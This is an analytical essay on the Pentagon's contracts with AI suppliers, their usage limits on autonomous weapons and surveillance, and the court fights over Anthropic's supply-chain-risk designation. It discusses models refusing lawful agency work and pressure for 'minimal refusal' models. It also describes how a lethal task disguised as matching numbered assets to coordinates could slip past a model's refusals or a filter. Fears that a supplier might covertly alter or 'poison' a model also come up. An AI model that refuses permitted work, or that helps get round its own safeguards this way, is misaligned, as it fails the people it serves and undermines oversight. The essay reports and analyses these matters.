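Treaty law excludes more, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. A commander may not release a swarm over an inhabited town if its software cannot tell fighters from residents. These rules concern who is likely to be hurt and what the attacker did to prevent it, but they do not require a person to approve each target. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and in November governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

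Most of the specific limits are therefore in department policy. Directive 3000.09, with its senior review, is the main one. Another is the promise to keep a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, which a senior defence official called "the Department's policy" in a statement to The Washington Post. A 2021 Pentagon memorandum also sets out six principles for responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

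Policy of this sort can be weak even while it is in force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six principles, but four of the ten officials who answered the survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are in a memo, which ranks below a department instruction. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

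A supplier could argue, with some merit, that a use is unlawful if it breaches the directive, since members of the armed forces must obey lawful orders and regulations. But this argument would not protect the supplier for long, because the department can waive the directive or, as Security Management points out, change its policies.

The January memorandum provides ways to do this quickly. Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his directions. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The senior review of autonomous weapons is one such requirement, but the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive it, and Hegseth did not explain which rule prevails. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks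 of imperfect alignment".

A supplier that accepts the "all lawful uses" clause accepts both the current policy and whatever replaces it. The supplier could protect itself from later changes by writing the current policy into the contract, but the contract would then again restrict uses that the law allows.

In practice, the department also decides whether a given operation is lawful, on advice from its own lawyers and often on secret facts. War on the Rocks describes American strikes on alleged drug smugglers as "legally dubious", while the administration maintains that they are legal. Under the clause, the administration's view would be enough for it to use the model in such a strike. A supplier that disagreed would have to find out about the strike and then convince a court.

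A usage limit has a similar problem. The supplier may claim the right to interpret its own ban, even though it knows less about the operation than the military does. Neither arrangement gives the decision to someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome.

### One request and four checks

Suppose an officer has forty armed drones and a language model that can give them orders. The officer asks the model to destroy the enemy's air-defence vehicles in a valley over the next two hours, assigning a drone to each vehicle as it appears, without waiting for approval. The request could face four checks before any drone attacks.

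| Check | Who applies it | Result under Anthropic's limits | Result under an "any lawful use" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The commander and military lawyers | Passes if the attack meets the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions | Unchanged |
| Department policy | Senior Pentagon officials | Needs review or a waiver if the model and drones count as an autonomous weapon | Unchanged |
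| Contract | The supplier, and the department's own contract lawyers | Fails, because the supplier forbids lethal autonomous warfare | Passes if the attack is lawful |
| Training | The model, as the supplier trained it | The model may comply or refuse | Unchanged, unless the department obtains a different model |

The commander may well be entitled to give the order if the valley is empty desert that a surveillance aircraft has just searched and the software recognises the vehicles reliably. The commander is probably not entitled to give it if farmers drive through the valley in trucks that resemble the targets. In both cases, the order's legality does not depend on whether a person approves each target.

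Department policy requires the two senior reviews for the system if officials treat the model and the drones as one autonomous weapon, which is the better reading of the directive. If they class the model as only planning software, they may conclude that no review is needed.

An "all lawful uses" clause removes the contract as a separate check. The contract then prohibits only what the law already prohibits, so it allows any request that passes the legal check. This is the important change for a supplier, because the contract was the only written limit beyond the law that the Pentagon could not waive or rewrite by itself.

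It is less certain how much protection is lost when the limit is removed. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it could not have stopped the officer. The limit would have worked mainly through the department's own lawyers, who might have warned the commander that the plan broke a contract. Some commanders would have listened. The limit would also have discouraged engineers from building the swarm around Claude.

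The training check remains, at least formally. But Hegseth demanded "models free from usage policy constraints", and an official could count a trained refusal as such a constraint. The Pentagon also reportedly asked OpenAI for a system that refuses fewer requests (Udinmwen 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). If a supplier agreed to such a request, that separate agreement would weaken the fourth check too. The department can also give the job to another company's model.

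Nobody can rely on a model to refuse to help plan an unsupervised attack. An officer's software might present the task as matching forty numbered assets to a list of coordinates, which looks like a delivery problem. A model that would refuse an explicit request may solve this one, because nothing in it identifies the assets as weapons or the coordinates as targets.

Hegseth's timetable puts pressure on the remaining check, the department's own review. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. If the swarm had passed its review with one model, officials would have only a month to decide whether it needed a new review with the replacement.

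### How other governments obtain commercial AI

Few governments publish the terms on which their armed forces buy AI. Outsiders learn about other countries' terms mostly from leaks, procurement notices and company announcements, and much of this information dates from 2025 or earlier.

Israel is the best documented case. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, stored a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After an internal review found evidence that supported parts of the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry.

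Microsoft could enforce its limit because it ran the servers, which Anthropic does not do for Claude Gov. But Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what to look for, and its reviewers did not open the customer's files, so they relied on Microsoft's own business records. The effect on the surveillance may have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

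Israel may also have secured terms similar to Hegseth's clause well before he did. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported on leaked documents about Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The contract reportedly bars the companies from cutting off Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. An Israeli finance ministry analysis reportedly concluded that the government could use any service for any purpose that Israeli law permits, apart from limits on copyright and resale. Google has maintained that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. The full contract is not public, and it covers cloud services generally, including AI models.

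China's armed forces have less need to negotiate, because Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A supplier can attach a licence to such a model but cannot withdraw the model once it has been downloaded. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model originally prohibited military use "in any way", but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard licence with no such restriction. Later that year, Reuters reported on procurement records, patents and research papers that showed Chinese military bodies and arms makers working with DeepSeek's models, including for a military vehicle from the state-owned manufacturer Norinco. Such records are evidence of intentions and purchases, but give little indication of what the army has in service.

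In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence forbade military use. There is no public sign that Beijing has demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. It may not need to, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company would have little chance to object publicly to a military request.

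Ukraine has bargained from a weaker position because it depends heavily on foreign suppliers and donors. Palantir has supplied software for its war effort since 2022, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had restricted Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service to control drones. Starlink is a communications service, not an AI model, but this was still a commercial supplier limiting an army's use of its product during a war.

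Ukraine often uses software built specifically for weapons, whose suppliers have no reason to forbid an attack. According to Tan, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, still chose the final targets on their screens, while software on each drone could adjust its flight after the drone lost the radio signal. No comparable Ukrainian demand on the makers of general AI models has become public.

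France has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral kept any usage limits. Either way, hosting the models itself would protect the ministry against a supplier that wanted to switch them off. France's stated limit on autonomous weapons was set by the government. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said that France would refuse to entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. A later French government could reverse that policy, just as a secretary of defense can replace Directive 3000.09.

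## How the AI companies answered: contract limits and model refusals

Of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, only Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Google, xAI and OpenAI accepted it, though they differ in the written limits they kept and in how far they let the government loosen their models' safeguards. The table gives each company's terms for classified networks, as far as outsiders knew them in early December 2026.

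| Company | Accepted the clause? | Limits that remain | Who enforces them | Is the contract text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic, by contract only; it could not see how the military used Claude | Heavily redacted 2025 contract; a court quoted the two limits |
| OpenAI | Yes | Directing autonomous weapons, and other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human; domestic surveillance | OpenAI, through its own filters and security-cleared staff | OpenAI published extracts; the government released redacted records |
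| Google | Yes | A statement that the system "is not intended for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Mainly the Pentagon; Google has no veto | Heavily redacted 2025 contract; press extracts of the classified deal |
| xAI | Yes | None known | The Pentagon, as far as is known | Heavily redacted 2025 contract only |
| Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Oracle | Yes, for "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | No |

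### Anthropic's two limits

The day before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic would not support two uses, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He described the second as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The contract worded the prohibitions differently, as "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion.

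The two descriptions of the weapons limit may not cover the same systems. Amodei's description would permit a weapon that selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, but a limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" could rule that weapon out.

His reasons for the two limits also differ. He considered mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values however well the technology works, and he thought the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought present models were too unreliable and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but by his account it did not accept. The weapons limit could therefore lapse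 if the models and safeguards improve, while better technology would only strengthen his case for the surveillance limit.

Anthropic was willing to allow many military uses of Claude. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the existing ones, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Someone still has to decide whether a particular operation falls within a forbidden area, and Anthropic rarely had the facts to do so. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

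Under Secretary Michael describes the terms as much broader. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic also forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's account, which mentions only two prohibitions. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's commercial policy, or of restrictions it had agreed to drop during the negotiations. Michael and Amodei each speak for a party to the dispute, but the court's account supports Amodei on this point.

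### OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons

OpenAI accepted the clause in two stages. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in February the company agreed to "all lawful uses" for the unclassified platform GenAI.mil, after months of deliberation over whether its employees would tolerate the deal. Some employees favoured it because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage. On 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic expired, OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called that deal "definitely rushed".

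The next day OpenAI published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines: no mass surveillance within the United States, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons systems, and no automation of high-stakes decisions such as "social credit".

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the department from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

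So OpenAI's ban applies only if some other rule already requires human control, and few rules do. Neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each target. The clearest case is probably nuclear weapons, where department policy keeps a human in the loop. If senior officials approved a drone swarm that hunts air-defence vehicles by itself, Anthropic's limit would forbid Claude from directing the swarm, while OpenAI's term would probably let an OpenAI model do it. The word "independently" weakens OpenAI's ban further, since a model that carries out a commander's general order is arguably not acting independently.

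The term still adds to existing policy because it could let OpenAI end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks its own internal rules. A supplier normally has no right to enforce those rules, but OpenAI's contract refers to them, so breaking them could also breach the contract. The contract also cites the directive's requirement of rigorous testing before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems.

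How effective this is depends on how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. The Government Accountability Office's October review gives some reason for doubt. The Pentagon group that helps teach staff the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ.

OpenAI claims that the contract also protects it if the laws and policies on autonomous weapons change, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contract law that this appears to be wrong. The published text gives that conclusion some support, because it attaches a date, 25 January 2023, only to the directive's testing requirement. The ban refers to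 "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could probably narrow the ban by rewriting the policy. Unpublished parts of the contract may include other relevant terms.

OpenAI obtained stronger contract language on surveillance within days. An addition announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. Amodei had complained that such purchases are legal, so this part of the contract may well go further than the law, although the new text also begins by referring to "applicable laws". OpenAI announced no similar change to the sentence on weapons.

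### The July principles

In July OpenAI published principles for all its national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that they apply to the Pentagon contract, and it also backs legislation on autonomous weapons.

In the principles, OpenAI opposes any system that identifies, selects and engages targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". Appropriate judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the duration and the area, but it does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". The company does not rule out targeting or offensive operations, though it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process.

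By this standard, an operator could launch a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy, which the Pentagon's directive classes as an autonomous weapon, as long as the area and time were fixed. OpenAI nevertheless maintains that the principles are consistent with its contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons systems. That could be true if the contract is stricter than the principles, but its published wording is not obviously stricter. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported that OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct such weapons, which matches the company's own description but omits the condition in the contract.

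The principles are more demanding where a person does review the machine's output. OpenAI promises to consider whether the reviewer can assess the output and intervene in practice. The principles are company policy, though, and OpenAI can revise them. It expects its decisions on individual projects to form a kind of "case law", which it has promised to share within the company but not with the public.

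### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI also limits where its models run by supplying them to the Pentagon only through the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", which here means running the model on a computer aboard the weapon.

The argument is sound for the last seconds of an attack. If the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link, the drone cannot reach a distant server, and even over a good link the answer may come too late. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres during a three-second delay.

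But that delay hardly matters if the model assigns targets ten minutes before impact. A model on a server could read incoming reports, choose which vehicles to destroy and send each drone a position. Simpler software on the drone could then find the vehicle and steer towards it. Such software seems to exist already, since the New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

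The Pentagon has also run a prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A model in the cloud could turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for such a swarm while the drones stayed connected. It could also write their targeting software beforehand, which would keep working after the connection was lost. A language model can therefore influence the choice of targets even if it runs only in the cloud and not on the weapon.

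The better argument for cloud hosting is that it may let the supplier see how its model is used. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, and claims that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable power over Claude Gov. It is unclear how much OpenAI sees, though. In its July principles, OpenAI mentions highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". A filter would also have to detect an attack in a prompt that might contain only numbered assets and coordinates.

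### Google, xAI and the later suppliers

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees had just signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such a deal, The Next Web reported. Under the contract, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control".

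As written, this covers more than OpenAI's published term, which does not mention target selection. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase has no legal weight. He says it signals that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports both opinions and quotes another sentence from the contract, which denies Google "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

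Google also agreed to adjust its models' safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised Google's agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Google still withdrew from one weapons project, the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. It can refuse to put its own engineers on such a project, but its access agreement gives it no veto if the Pentagon uses Gemini for something similar.

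Less is known about xAI. It accepted the clause early and, like Google, removed some restrictions from its models, according to Albergotti. It reached a deal for classified systems in February, and no remaining limits are publicly known.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text by 20 July, and whether the department had offered any of these companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. Warren is an outspoken critic of the administration's military policy, but her questions matter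 to anyone comparing the suppliers. Microsoft, for example, cut off services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and outsiders do not know whether it kept the power to do the same to the Pentagon.

### The contract records released in September

In September, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), besides selling software, all four companies had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. The Pentagon hoped this work would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

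Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the limits that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI claim to set. The records show closer cooperation than the companies had advertised. But the phrase "autonomous systems" can include unarmed vehicles and software agents, and Anthropic had openly offered to help make models more reliable for weapons. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that any company had agreed to break its own limit.

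An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their classified work because The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent agreements with those companies.

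The most disputed document is version P00003 of OpenAI's contract. It required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes what happened when its reporter asked whether the clause was in force.

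A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked him to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

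Officials may have released the wrong file, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The Pentagon's denial would also be true if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February and a later version had then replaced it, but in that case OpenAI's denial would be false. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Only the signed version of P00003 could settle the matter, and neither side had provided it when the article appeared. OpenAI does say, however, that the Pentagon asked for the language.

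### Why permission and refusal are different

In its February deal for GenAI.mil, OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" but offered the same ChatGPT it gives the public, with the usual safeguards. The model can therefore still decline requests that the contract permits.

A promise of minimal refusal rates would go further than permission, because it would require OpenAI to supply the Pentagon with a model that seldom refuses. Frequent refusals could then breach the contract. Google's promise to adjust its filters could have a similar effect, but only when the government asks for a change. Suppliers also have a legal reason to keep refusals rare. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court cited Claude's past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them.

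Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but a lower refusal rate could also mean the supplier has corrected needless refusals, such as those that hindered staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of 10,000 requests, or 500. If the supplier cuts the rate to 0.5%, the model refuses only 50, which is 450 fewer. The rate alone does not show how many of those 450 refusals were justified. If 460 of the original 500 were mistakes, the supplier could in principle remove 450 mistakes and keep every justified refusal. But if only 300 were mistakes, the supplier would also have to remove at least 150 justified refusals.

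The two sides would also disagree about which refusals were justified. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could count every refusal of a lawful request as a mistake. A supplier that forbids fully autonomous weapons would want its model to refuse to direct an unsupervised swarm even if the attack was lawful. An outsider would need to read the refused requests to judge between them, but requests made on a classified network are likely to stay secret.

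## When a supplier's limits count as a security risk

The Pentagon does not have to buy a model whose limits it dislikes. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department's work to another supplier. But in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation also keeps its products out of other firms' defence work. Two courts then disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated limit can count as a threat to the supply chain.

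### What the two statutes require

Congress wrote the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the department open to attack through its suppliers. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on, disrupt or degrade the system.

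The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that a person will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the statute's definition of this risk in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

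Both statutes require the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A supplier can challenge a designation under the 2018 act only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. A supplier has 60 days from the notice to bring a challenge under that act, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

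| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Last item in the list of acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Supplier's chance to respond first | The statute does not require one | Normally required, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
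| Status in early December | Struck down | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The threat to compel supply

Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that if the company still refused the "all lawful uses" clause, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. This Korean War-era law lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence. Hegseth would have used it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without limits, which seems the opposite of treating the company as a risk. He did not invoke the act.

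Amodei objected that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They could both be true, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry about a supplier that might withhold it. But the threats do conflict if the danger is sabotage, because a government that expected a company to sabotage its software would hardly force the company to deliver it. The threat to compel supply therefore weakens the government's case under the 2010 statute, which refers to adversaries and subversion, more than its case under the 2018 act.

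### The government's reasons

Both designations came from a single determination by Hegseth, dated 3 March. The supporting analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome on social media.

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's two limits. For example, a model that a ship's crew relied on to sort radar tracks might refuse to mark an incoming missile as a target.

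He gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

The evidence for the second and fourth reasons is thin. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. This resembles the disputed conversation about a nuclear missile. If Michael's account is accurate, a commander would have had good reason to worry, but Anthropic denies having put missile defence in doubt.

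The fourth reason rests on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, apparently about the Maduro raid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's morality or just Claude's ability to do the work. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

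The government gave up its main argument during the litigation. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it cannot access a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a later version.

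### Why Judge Lin struck down the first designation

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, held that the 2010 statute is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not subverting anything. She found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the statute would no longer restrict the secretary at all.

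Hegseth also skipped required steps. He stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discusses any. The department's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, supplied it.

Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Two events after the formal designation fit poorly with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after it, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity.

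The government told the court that, whatever its contractual rights, it feared hidden changes to the model. That rules out a possible explanation for the email, which is that the danger lay in the contract terms and a deal would have removed them.

This concession also mattered to the free-speech claim. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. It argued that Anthropic would have created the same risk by refusing the clause silently. Lin replied that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the department granted it clearances and praised its work. The memo cited the company's conduct in the press, and Hegseth condemned its "rhetoric" in his announcement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation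 of the First Amendment.

She also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to hear the allegations and answer them before the government acted. The company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models, and the government had shown no urgent reason to skip this step.

Hegseth's announcement had also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to military work. The government conceded that no statute authorised this ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Anthropic lost one of its claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the department can still end its contracts lawfully.

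Lin's reasoning seems weakest on subcontractors. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not protect it from Claude being built into another company's product. She answered that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo and that existing rules appear to cover it. But the rule she quoted applies to subcontractors that are already suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded, or that face debarment. It also exempts off-the-shelf products, which could well include the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

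### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

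The majority took the position that courts owe the department more deference on national security, then held that the 2018 act does not require hostile intent. CCIA reports that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. The question is therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority distinguished Lin's ruling because the 2010 statute uses different words.

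The majority then found that Anthropic had this kind of control, because the company trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. It cited Claude's past refusals as evidence that the control mattered. It also gave weight to the company's reservations about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the decision.

The refusals are weak evidence of a supplier controlling military operations. Lin's opinion describes only one episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the version made for national security. But the episode shows that safeguards trained into a model can stop an agency from doing lawful work. On the majority's reading of the act, that matters even if nobody intended the safeguards to have this effect.

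Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option. It excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic's later response did not change Hegseth's mind. It discounted the department's continued use of Claude because it considered that work limited. This last point is the least convincing part of its account, because Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the changeover. That was sensible if the department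 could not manage without Claude in a war, but it suggests that he did not think sabotage was imminent.

### Can an open restriction be a supply-chain risk?

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. According to CCIA, she concluded from the act's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce a limit the department thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

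The text partly supports each side. The majority can point out that "maliciously" modifies only one of the four verbs and would be unnecessary if all of them already implied malice. Congress also referred to a person rather than an adversary. Against the majority's reading, lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and this list begins with sabotage. The majority's definition of "manipulate" is also so broad that it describes ordinary manufacturing, since every company arranges and controls the design of what it sells.

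Suppose three models each fail to warn a ship's crew of an incoming missile. An engineer secretly trained the first model to fail. The second model's supplier had told the navy in writing that the model would not help select targets. The third model fails because of a training error. Henderson's reading covers only the first model, while the majority's also covers the second and perhaps the third.

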